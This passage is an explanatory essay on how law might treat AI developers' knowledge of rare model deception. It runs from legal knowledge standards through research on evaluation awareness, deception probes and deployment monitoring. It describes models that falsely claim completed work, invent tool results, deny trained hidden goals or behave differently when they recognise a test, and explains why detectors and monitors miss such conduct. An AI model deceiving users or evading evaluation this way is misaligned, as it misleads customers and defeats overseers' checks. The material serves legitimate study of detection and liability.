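# What AI developers should be deemed to know about hard-to-detect deception in deployed models

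## What does it mean to be deemed to know something?

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and releases it for others to use. The best-known models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. A language model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well, rather than from code written line by line. The developer then learns how the model behaves largely by trying it out. Some models mislead their users. If a model does this rarely or does it well, its developer may sell it for months without noticing.

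Courts and regulators often need to decide what a defendant knew. Actual knowledge is what the party in fact knew. Sometimes the law also treats a party as knowing a fact because reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, or say that the party "should have known".

The U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish actual from constructive knowledge in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a dispute over retirement savings. Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, while the company's retirement funds were putting more money into hedge funds and other expensive assets. The plan's administrators emailed him links to notices explaining this, and their records showed that he visited the website repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the notices. Federal law gave him six years to sue, but only three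 from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. He sued within the six years, but more than three years after the notices were made available. The Court held unanimously that a person actually knows only what he is aware of, "however close at hand the fact might be". Sulyma would probably have lost under a constructive standard. The Court also recalled an earlier ruling that the word "discovery" alone in a filing deadline covers what a diligent plaintiff would have learned, so the legislature's choice of word can determine which standard applies.

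### The ladder of mental states

American law grades a defendant's state of mind, roughly from worst to most innocent. A grocer can illustrate all the grades.

The grocer sees a jar of oil break in aisle four and leaves it there. That is actual knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, defines acting knowingly as being aware that a circumstance exists, or being aware that a result is practically certain to follow. (It puts purpose one step higher: the grocer wants somebody to fall. Few people suspect a developer of wanting its product to deceive customers, so purpose matters less here.)

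Now suppose she hears glass shatter, is almost sure what has happened, and takes the long way to the till to avoid seeing it. This is willful blindness, which means believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Criminal law treats it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) found an early version of the idea in its 1899 decision about a bank officer who certifies checks while keeping himself ignorant of whether the customer has any money.

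Recklessness requires less than knowledge. The grocer knows that the freezer leaks on hot afternoons, and on one of them she opens the aisle without putting down a mat. She does not know that there is water on the floor, but she knows there is a serious risk of it and goes ahead anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

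Constructive knowledge requires no awareness at all. The freezer has never leaked before, and the grocer neither suspects a puddle nor has been told of one, but it has been there since morning and no one on her staff has walked the aisle. Under the model jury instruction in the South Carolina Bar's *§ 31-23 Premises Liability* (2016), she has constructive knowledge if the puddle has been there so long that a party using reasonable care should have discovered it. Five minutes would not be long enough. Reasonable care means the precautions a reasonable party would take in the circumstances, and failing to take them is negligence. In *Global-Tech*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise distinguished a reckless defendant, who knows of the risk, from a negligent one, who should have known of it but did not.

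Strict liability is the lowest standard, and it applies regardless of what the defendant knew or how careful she was. In many American states, a customer injured by a splinter of glass in a sealed tin may recover damages from the grocer who sold it, even though the grocer could not have found the glass without opening the tin. The Congressional Research Service, in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, describes a statute that uses both the lowest and the highest standards. A company that itself infringes a patent is strictly liable, but one that induces somebody else to infringe is liable only if it knew or was willfully blind.

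Legal usage does not always follow this ladder. FindLaw's legal dictionary also defines "actual knowledge" as awareness of information that would make a reasonable person inquire. In *Sulyma*, the Court called a similar definition in another dictionary "somewhat puzzling" and declined to read it into the statute. Consumer-product law defines "knowing" even more broadly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2013), the federal agency for the safety of household goods, reproduces a statutory definition that covers knowledge the law presumes a reasonable person to have, including what they would have learned by taking due care. A prosecutor applying the *Model Penal Code* could not use the word that way. A statute that forbids "knowingly" releasing a deceptive model could therefore mean two quite different things, depending on how it defines the word.

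### What turns on the rung

For ordinary compensation, constructive knowledge is usually enough. Negligence is a fault-based claim, and *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes the fault as undue carelessness. An injured person must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. Ignorance is not a defense if a careful party would have known. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove even carelessness.

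Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. American courts tend to reserve them for malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety, which puts the threshold at about recklessness. For a large company, punitive damages can matter more than the finding of fault itself.

Criminal guilt usually has the same threshold. Where a criminal statute does not mention a mental state, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. Negligence is enough only if the legislature says so, and even then it must be a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than a civil plaintiff has to prove. The Code also allows absolute liability, mainly for minor violations and for offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

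Whether someone acted knowingly or recklessly can change a prison sentence by years. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a man had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The maximum sentence was ten years, but three earlier violent felonies would trigger a fifteen-year minimum. One of his three was a reckless assault. Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the statute covered only force directed at another person, and that reckless conduct did not meet that test. A fifth justice reached the same result by another route, so the fifteen-year minimum did not apply. A knowing assault would have counted. The plurality's example of knowing conduct was a getaway driver who would prefer a clear road but sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps going.

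Knowledge can also trigger a reporting deadline. Under a rule dating from 1978, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) expects a firm to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a dangerous defect. If the information is unclear, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the Commission deems the firm to have received and considered everything that a reasonable and diligent investigation would have produced, even if the firm did not investigate. A firm therefore gains very little by ignoring a worrying complaint.

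### What the developer knew, could have found, and had to look for

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane frames the issue for the makers of AI systems as two questions: "Did they know? Should they have known?" The second question conflates whether the developer could have found the fact with whether it had any duty to look for it.

Test reports, messages and the memories of staff are evidence of what a developer knew. What it could have found depends on which methods exist, how often they work and how much searching the company can afford. These facts do not settle what the developer had a duty to look for, because that is a judgment about how much care one party owes another.

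Choi describes some of what the duty requires. A court would expect anyone who builds AI models to be familiar with what a reasonably prudent modeler knows, and would not excuse ignorance of a commonly used technique. Keeping up with the rest of the industry may not be enough if the whole industry takes too little care. But the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. So there can be facts that a developer had no duty to find, even though it could have found them with the newest method from a research laboratory.

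A developer might also skip a test that any careful company would have run but that would have shown nothing. That developer was careless, but it can argue, as Choi notes of safety measures generally, that the missing precaution would not have prevented the injury. Constructive knowledge therefore requires both that reasonable care called for a search and that the search had a good enough chance of succeeding. Much of the disagreement about AI developers comes from people who have established one of these conditions and assume the other.

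The product-safety rule is a useful comparison because it separates two ways a firm can be deemed to know something. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as having whatever information has reached an employee able to appreciate its significance. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge, meaning one person's knowledge that the law attributes to another. Separately, the Commission deems the firm to know what it would have known had it used due care to check "complaints or other representations". This is constructive knowledge, although the regulation puts both under the heading "Imputed knowledge". The firm's duty to check is clearest when it has received something that needs checking. A customer whose toaster catches fire will complain, but a customer deceived by a model has no reason to, because they think everything went well.

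### What counts as model deception

Model deception occurs when a model systematically causes false beliefs in its users or developer although its own information or reasoning indicates otherwise. A model can meet this definition without being conscious, wanting anything or feeling anything.

Deception differs from honest error in that it conflicts with the model's own information. If a model gives the wrong tax deadline because its training text had the wrong deadline, the user ends up with a false belief, but the model's answer matches the information it had. If the model has just processed a document containing the correct deadline and regularly reports a different one, it is deceiving the user. The misreporting must be regular, because a single garbled answer is a different kind of fault.

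The definition also excludes deception that a user asks for, such as a con man's patter for a novel or a fake invoice for a fraud. The invoice may well deceive a supplier, but the user asked for it and knows it is fake, so the legal questions are about misuse.

Some cases of possible deception are hard to classify. Rane points out that language models, when asked why they made a decision, can give persuasive explanations that do not match how they made it. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether the false explanations are systematic and on what the model's internal workings contained at the time, which an outsider cannot determine from the answer alone.

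Developers have three main ways of looking for deception. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, usually before release, to make a model misbehave in order to expose its faults. An interpretability check examines the model's internal activity, and not only its outputs, for signs of a trait such as deception. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how the model behaves once customers are using it. All three methods miss some deception, and some miss a lot of it.

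### A hypothetical: the bookkeeping agent

Suppose a developer trains and releases an agent that keeps the books for small businesses. One of its jobs is reconciliation, which means checking that a company's ledger matches its bank statement. The agent handles 10 million sessions a month. In 1 session in 50,000, or 200 a month, it hides a failed reconciliation and reports success. Before release, the developer ran 3,000 tests and saw no such case. Even if the tests closely resembled real sessions, the chance of seeing none would be about 94%.

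This is model deception rather than error, because the agent has the failed match in its working data and reports the opposite to the customer month after month. The customers believe their books balance, and some will pay taxes or borrow money based on that belief.

If the law counts only actual knowledge, the developer is not responsible, and neither is a competitor that sells a similar agent without testing it. The competitor has also saved the cost of testing and has no records that could embarrass it later. Rane finds it paradoxical that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behavior, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. A rule that excuses ignorance weakens that incentive further.

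The opposite rule would assume that the developer knows everything its model does. The developer would be treated as having known about all 200 false reports a month from the first day, as though somebody had read 10 million sessions and recognized the bad ones. That is harsher than strict liability, which makes a company pay without accusing it of anything. Choi doubts that even strict liability works well where developers do not know how to avoid the harm at reasonable cost, because penalties cannot push them to use knowledge they lack. Assuming knowledge would also blame the developer, and possibly expose it to punitive damages or a criminal charge, over a fact that perhaps nobody could have found.

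## How much of a model's deception can a developer detect?

Whether anyone could have found the bookkeeping agent's 200 false reports a month depends on how often the agent deceives, how often a given method detects deception when it is present, and how often that method flags honest work. Research published in 2026 gives figures for all three, though rarely for the same model or the same kind of deception.

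### Tests before release

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that developers and outside evaluators increasingly rely on automated red-teaming. A common form is the alignment audit, which looks for harmful tendencies rather than missing skills. An auditor model invents a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the result of every tool call by the tested model. A judge model then scores the transcript. The open-source tool Petri runs audits this way. The tested model may notice that the scenario is invented.

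Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a customer, so test results can make it look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it has recognized a test, or badly because it has recognized a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) treats these as two separate problems. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in a majority of samples, whether internet services such as GitHub were real. Alarming test results, like reassuring ones, are therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves with customers than they appear to be.

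In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which shows how much work a realistic test takes. The researchers gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models from Anthropic, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario gave the model AI research to do and an opportunity to sabotage it. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model was helping to change itself or a different model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. They also rebuilt the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that the scenarios would resemble ordinary work.

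Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but the people who read a subset of those concluded that all were false alarms. Souly and colleagues treat this as initial evidence only, since a model might sabotage research under conditions their scenarios did not include.

The researchers also searched the models' outputs and written reasoning for signs that they had noticed the test. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so that result is hard to interpret. They then showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The models did little better than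 guessing on everyday coding tasks, where the best scored 62%, but they usually picked out the test on the sabotage scenarios.

Souly and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the setting from the task. They had made the setting realistic, but the models often flagged the sabotage tasks as unusually sensitive. That clue may be unavoidable when models do not yet do the task in real life. A developer of a bookkeeping agent can make a realistic test more easily, because the agent routinely reconciles ledgers and the developer can copy real jobs.

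Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. The research found them on about 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive code, but in under 1% of real conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model later does not reveal whether it recognized the test while it was working. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

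More testing of the same kind cannot correct the error that arises when a model schemes less because it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If being in a test suppresses the behavior by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. Repeating the test would make the developer more certain of the 5% figure without revealing the higher rate.

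More realistic tests can help, up to a point. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft each of its moves several times and keep the version that looked most like real use. They then showed the tested model two transcripts, one from the audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the audit were a perfect imitation, the model would choose it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10% before the change, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 7% of the time, up from 2%. The more realistic audits also revealed different faults in Opus 4.8, including that it reported actions it had not performed during long tasks. This is the same fault as the bookkeeping agent's, and it had less opportunity to appear in the shorter, less realistic audits.

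*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to replace invented scenarios with real conversations. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and after release they graded real traffic in the same way.

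The simulation closed most of the gap in evaluation awareness between tests and production. Between 1.20% and 26.80% of GPT-5.2's samples in conventional alignment tests included a statement that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in production traffic, meaning conversations with real users. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, whereas the conventional tests were off by a factor of at least 67. The improvement also appeared in a measure that did not depend on such statements. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, used to classify transcripts, labeled at least 98.9% of the conventional ones as tests and 5.38% of the production ones, and the rate for simulated conversations was again within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

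The simulation's forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 involved a small deception called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then found 35.2. They attribute the miss to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which they think engineers can mostly fix.

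### How many tests would it take?

If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* tests show it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the bookkeeping agent, the developer's 3,000 tests had only about a 6% chance of showing a case. To raise that to 95%, even with tests that match real use perfectly, the developer needs about 150,000. (A good approximation for 95% is three divided by *p*.)

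After 3,000 clean tests, the developer can still be fairly confident that the behavior occurs in fewer than 1 session in 1,000, because at that rate it would have shown up in the tests with a probability of about 95%. But in a service with 10 million sessions a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 false reports a month.

The figure of 150,000 tests is the best case because it assumes that the reviewer spots the deception every time. If the reviewer spots it 60% of the time, the developer needs 250,000 tests. If the agent deceives a tenth as often in tests as in use, the developer needs 1.5 million tests even with perfect review, and if it never deceives in tests, no number of tests will reveal the deception.

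The bookkeeping agent's hypothetical rate of 1 in 50,000 is just below OpenAI's own detection limit. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior. Assuming the audit would surface any kind that appeared at least ten times, they calculated that they could reliably detect a behavior occurring in 0.00286% of cases, or about 1 in 35,000. The bookkeeping agent's behavior would appear 14 times on average in a sample of that size, but fewer than ten times in about 11% of such samples. A large developer would therefore probably find it, but could not guarantee it. Williams and colleagues concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that severe behaviors in general may be too rare to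 sample directly.

Some statistical methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that uses an altered, less safe copy of a model, which produces harmful outputs often enough to count, then adjusts the count mathematically to estimate the rate in the original. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If the same reduction held for the bookkeeping agent, the developer would need 7,500 to 15,000 tests instead of 150,000. That is far from certain, because the method estimates how often a harmful answer follows a given request, and the developer would still have to know which requests to try and what a harmful answer looks like.

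### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to flag a property such as falsehood. Using a probe does not make a rare deception more frequent, so the arithmetic above still applies to testing. But a probe takes little compute, so a developer could run it on a great many sessions.

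Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a common recipe for training a probe. They give the model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a deceptive one, and record the activations each time. They leave out the last few fragments of the statement so that the probe cannot just learn to recognize false sentences. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the honest recordings from the deceptive ones. That sum serves as a score for new text.

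Somebody must then decide how high a score triggers a flag. The usual way is to score material known to be honest and set the threshold so that only 1% or 2% of it is wrongly flagged. That percentage is the false-positive rate. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC takes in every possible threshold, a probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss most deception at the strict thresholds that a busy service would need.

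*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported very good results for probes trained on FIBS, the researchers' collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a second one. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of the best language models that monitored only the agents' visible actions. The researchers scored the probes against the labels of a judge model, which decided whether each step served the secret task. This was easier than a developer's job, because the researchers had planted the secret task and knew what it was.

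Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on lies that no reader could detect from the transcript. They used eight copies of a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They counted a denial as false if the copy had been trained to pursue that goal and true if it had not. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight copies. One copy steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company, and the probe detected 94% of its false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. That copy was also trained to behave like the original model when its instructions identified the user as a free customer, and in those cases the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free customers, in which case its denials were not lies and the probe was right not to flag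 them.

That explanation is plausible but hard to check. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field, where models that researchers train to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A low catch rate can then mean either that the probe is bad or that the answers were wrongly labeled as lies. A court assessing how well a detector works would face the same problem, because the usual experiment requires someone to establish what the model represented internally before judging whether the model misreported it.

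*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring deception without reference to the agent's beliefs. The agents did everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment services, under pressures such as a corrupted file or a limit on searches. Nobody told them to lie. In one job, an agent used up its permitted searches, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted every eligible one. A judge model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and did not count an honestly reported failure as deception. Among sessions on which the judge reached a decision, it found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's, 1.73% of GPT-6 Astra's and 24.84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

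Zhang and colleagues' probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, almost the same as the FIBS probes. It was tested on only 37 deceptive sessions. At a 2% false-positive rate it caught 21 of them (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%). These false-positive rates make the probe look more accurate than it was, because they were measured per turn, while catches were counted per session, and sessions in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false flags fell independently on each turn, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest sessions of that length, and a 1% rate about 15%.

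The two studies' results differ partly because of their designs. Zhang and colleagues call their probe experiment preliminary. They had no access to the internal activity of the agents they tested, so they replayed the transcripts through a different model and probed that one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had far more training data and read the activations of the agents themselves, as a developer could with its own product. But unprompted false reports about unfinished work are much closer to the bookkeeping agent's conduct than secret instructions are. I would not use either figure to predict how well a probe would work on that agent, and no published study has measured how well probes detect conduct that rare.

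A probe trained on one kind of deception may also miss another. In a February 2026 paper, Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten sets of responses from a small model, Gemma 2 9B, using the benchmarks' own labels as ground truth. One benchmark, for example, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe had 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set after seeing the results gave 0.797. That is the most that choosing among these probes in advance could have achieved on these sets.

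Probes trained on examples from the set they were tested on did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the deception. A developer that has already collected examples of a deception can therefore build a good detector for it, but the bookkeeping developer has no examples because it has not discovered the deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same pattern in another small model, using a language model's labels as ground truth. Their probe, trained on role-played deception, scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other sets, while probes trained on the same set they were tested on scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

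In *The Geometry of Lies*, published in November, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models. Some lies were especially hard to detect because the model denied knowing an answer in exactly the words of an honest denial. These results may be compatible with those of the FIBS study, because nearly all the probes in that study improved with model size, and its largest models are much larger than the main model here.

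### Monitoring in use

After release, customers run 10 million sessions a month with the bookkeeping agent, and it deceives in 200 of them. The developer no longer has to wait for the behavior to occur, but it has to identify those 200 sessions.

Suppose a developer's model has about 10 million honest sessions and 200 deceptive ones each month. A detector that catches 60% of the deceptive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would produce 120 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly 1 flag in 830 would be real. This is the base-rate problem: honest sessions outnumber deceptive ones by 50,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest sessions produces far more false flags than true ones. The table below varies the false-positive rate and keeps the catch rate at 60%. This assumption favors the detector, since a stricter threshold normally catches fewer deceptive sessions.

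| False-positive rate per session | True flags a month | False flags a month | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | about 100,000 | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 120 | about 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 120 | about 1,000 | 11% |
| 0.001% | 120 | about 100 | 55% |

If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, 100,000 flags take about 8,300 hours, which is a month's work for some 50 people. (Whether reasonable care demands that much is a separate question.)

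But the developer can learn that its agent has a problem without checking every flag. If reviewers check 2,500 flags at random, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case. Without the detector, they would have to read 150,000 sessions for the same chance. Checking 2,500 flags takes about 210 hours, a little more than a month's work for one person. So a detector that is nearly useless for protecting individual customers could still be a good way to discover that the deception exists, which is what matters for constructive knowledge. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize a real case when they see one, and that the 60% catch rate holds for a deception nobody has seen before. The results on mismatched probes give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

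Williams and colleagues had language models grade GPT-5.4's replies to users, and the graders could see the model's reasoning. Per 100,000 replies, they found 322 that presented information as true although the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, 259 that claimed to have completed work the model had not done, and 207 that misstated or invented the results of tools. The bookkeeping agent in the hypothetical also claimed to have done work it had not done. If one reply counts as one session, GPT-5.4's rate was about 130 times as high.

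These figures also limit the graders' false alarm rate. If the graders flagged 259 of 100,000 replies for claiming that unfinished work was done, they wrongly flagged at most about 0.26% of honest replies, well under the 1% assumed above. The figures do not measure how many cases the graders missed. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often depends on finding the model's intent in its written reasoning, and that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

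Monitoring also covers only the traffic a developer can look at. The OpenAI team left out users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve models, as well as enterprise customers and software that connects directly to the models. A business product such as the bookkeeping agent could easily be excluded for these reasons. Any legal duty to keep checking for deception after release has to take that gap into account.

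### Sorting deception by how findable it is

Developers can already detect some deception. The clearest cases are fairly common and contradict a record, such as a tool's output or a log of completed actions. Examples include GPT-5.4's claims to have finished work it had not finished, and the false reports that Zhang and colleagues caught by comparing an agent's words with its actions. Detecting these did not require working out what the model believed. With access to enough real conversations, a developer can also find many of these behaviors before release.

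A developer can detect other deception, but only with a lot of work. Some deceptive behavior is so rare that finding one example takes hundreds of thousands of realistic tests, or weeks of checking flags that are mostly false alarms. Lies about the model's own knowledge or goals are also hard to detect when the transcript alone cannot show whether the statement is false. To detect these, the developer needs access to the model's internal activity, suitable training examples and some independent way to establish the truth.

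Known methods cannot detect some deception. A false statement that occurs once in 10 million sessions, contradicts no record and leaves the customer satisfied gives a developer almost no evidence of deception. The same is true of behavior that arises only in circumstances absent from both the tests and the monitored traffic. If a developer tests more widely and finds nothing, it has more reason to think such behavior is unlikely, but it cannot rule it out.

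The bookkeeping agent could belong in either of the first two groups, depending on whether the developer knows what to look for. A developer who doesn't know could find its false reports only with a lot of effort. But each false report contradicts the failed match in the session's own data. The hard part is thinking to compare every success message with the result of the match. A short, ordinary program could then find all 200 in the first month, without a probe and with hardly any false flags.

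The groups also change quickly. In June 2026, *Did you lie?* found probes ineffective on models trained to hide a goal. By October, Hollinsworth and colleagues had probes that worked well on most of the same models. A developer that released such a model in May could fairly have said that no known probe would expose the lie, but by November that claim would have been much harder to justify.

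## What were manufacturers of hidden hazards held to know?

In product liability law, an excuse can expire within months as scientific methods improve. Makers of asbestos insulation, antibiotics and breast implants told American courts that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the product. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense. It depends on whether the danger was knowable, meaning that a scientist could have discovered it with the methods of the day, even if none did.

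In most of these cases, the injured person claimed that the seller should have warned of a danger, not that the factory had made the product badly. A seller cannot warn of a danger it does not know about, so judges had to decide how much knowledge to expect of sellers.

### The manufacturer as expert

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when a scarring of the lungs called asbestosis disabled him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued but died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against six manufacturers who had never warned insulation workers.

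The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But doctors had reported asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924 and in insulation workers by 1934, and one of the manufacturers' own experts agreed that the danger of inhaling asbestos was common knowledge in the 1930s. The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards, which found only three cases among insulation workers and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear. A survey published in 1965 found signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers. The bookkeeping developer's 3,000 clean tests have a similar weakness, since they would probably have come out clean even if the model were deceptive.

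The Fifth Circuit held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Because an expert keeps up with the science, the law presumes that a manufacturer knows what researchers have published. The court thought it even more important that a manufacturer test and inspect its own product. Its research must be in proportion to the danger, and it may not wait for others to report a danger first. None of the defendants had tested how its product affected insulation workers. Industrial hygienists had recommended limits on asbestos dust since 1947, but no defendant had checked whether the workers' exposure exceeded those limits.

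The jury had found the manufacturers strictly liable, but the court required them to warn only of dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledged that this is essentially the negligence standard. The jury had also found that two of the six manufacturers were not negligent in failing to warn of the same danger for which it held them strictly liable. The judges called this puzzling but let it stand.

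A manufacturer may have to warn of a risk even when the probability of harm is low. The court relied on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1968 decision about a polio vaccine that gave polio to roughly one person in a million. The judges in *Davis* rejected the manufacturer's view that the risk was too small to matter, because people should be able to choose whether to run even a tiny risk of death or major disability. The bookkeeping agent's rate of 1 session in 50,000 is 20 times as high, but false books are much less serious than polio, so *Davis* does not show that the agent's customers needed a warning.

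Under *Borel*, a court would presume the bookkeeping developer had read the 2026 studies in which models reported completing work they had not done. The developer would have had to test its own agent for the same fault rather than wait for a customer or a university to find it. If it had never done so, it would be in much the same position as the asbestos companies. It has a better case because it ran 3,000 tests, but a jury would have to decide whether that number was in proportion to what customers could lose.

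### Liability for the undiscoverable

Asbestos manufacturers made a more careful version of the argument in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). They said that before the 1960s American doctors had thought only textile-mill workers were in danger, because those workers breathed far more dust than anyone in a shipyard. The workers and widows who had sued disputed this. Without settling the dispute, the court assumed that nobody could have known of the danger to other workers, and held unanimously that this was no defense.

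Their method came from John Wade, a law school dean. A court assumes that the seller knew of the danger, then asks whether it would have been careless to sell the product as it did. If the seller gave no warning, the answer will usually be yes, because a warning costs almost nothing and leaves the product just as useful.

The justices called this "imputing" knowledge to the manufacturer. In a footnote they described the imputation as a legal fiction, another way of saying that the seller's knowledge is irrelevant. It differs from attributing an employee's knowledge to an employer, since perhaps nobody knew.

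The footnote answers part of the objection to presuming that a developer knows everything its model does. A court that uses this legal fiction makes the developer pay without finding that anybody at the company knew about the false reports. The fiction therefore cannot support a criminal prosecution or punitive damages.

The bookkeeping developer would lose under *Beshada* despite its 3,000 clean tests, and no number of additional clean tests would change the result.

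### New Jersey draws back

Two years after deciding *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court took a different view in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), and three of the justices who had joined *Beshada* agreed with it. Carol Ann Feldman was born in 1960. From late that year to the end of 1963, her father, a doctor and pharmacist, gave her the tetracycline antibiotic Declomycin for childhood infections, and her teeth grew in gray.

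In 1956, researchers reported that tetracycline accumulated in the growing teeth and bones of mice. A 1959 article described darkly stained teeth in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. In November 1962 the manufacturer, Lederle, proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its tetracyclines carry a warning about children's teeth. The FDA agreed for all of them except Declomycin, for which it said there was practically no specific clinical evidence. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about Declomycin in 1963, and the company added the warning that December.

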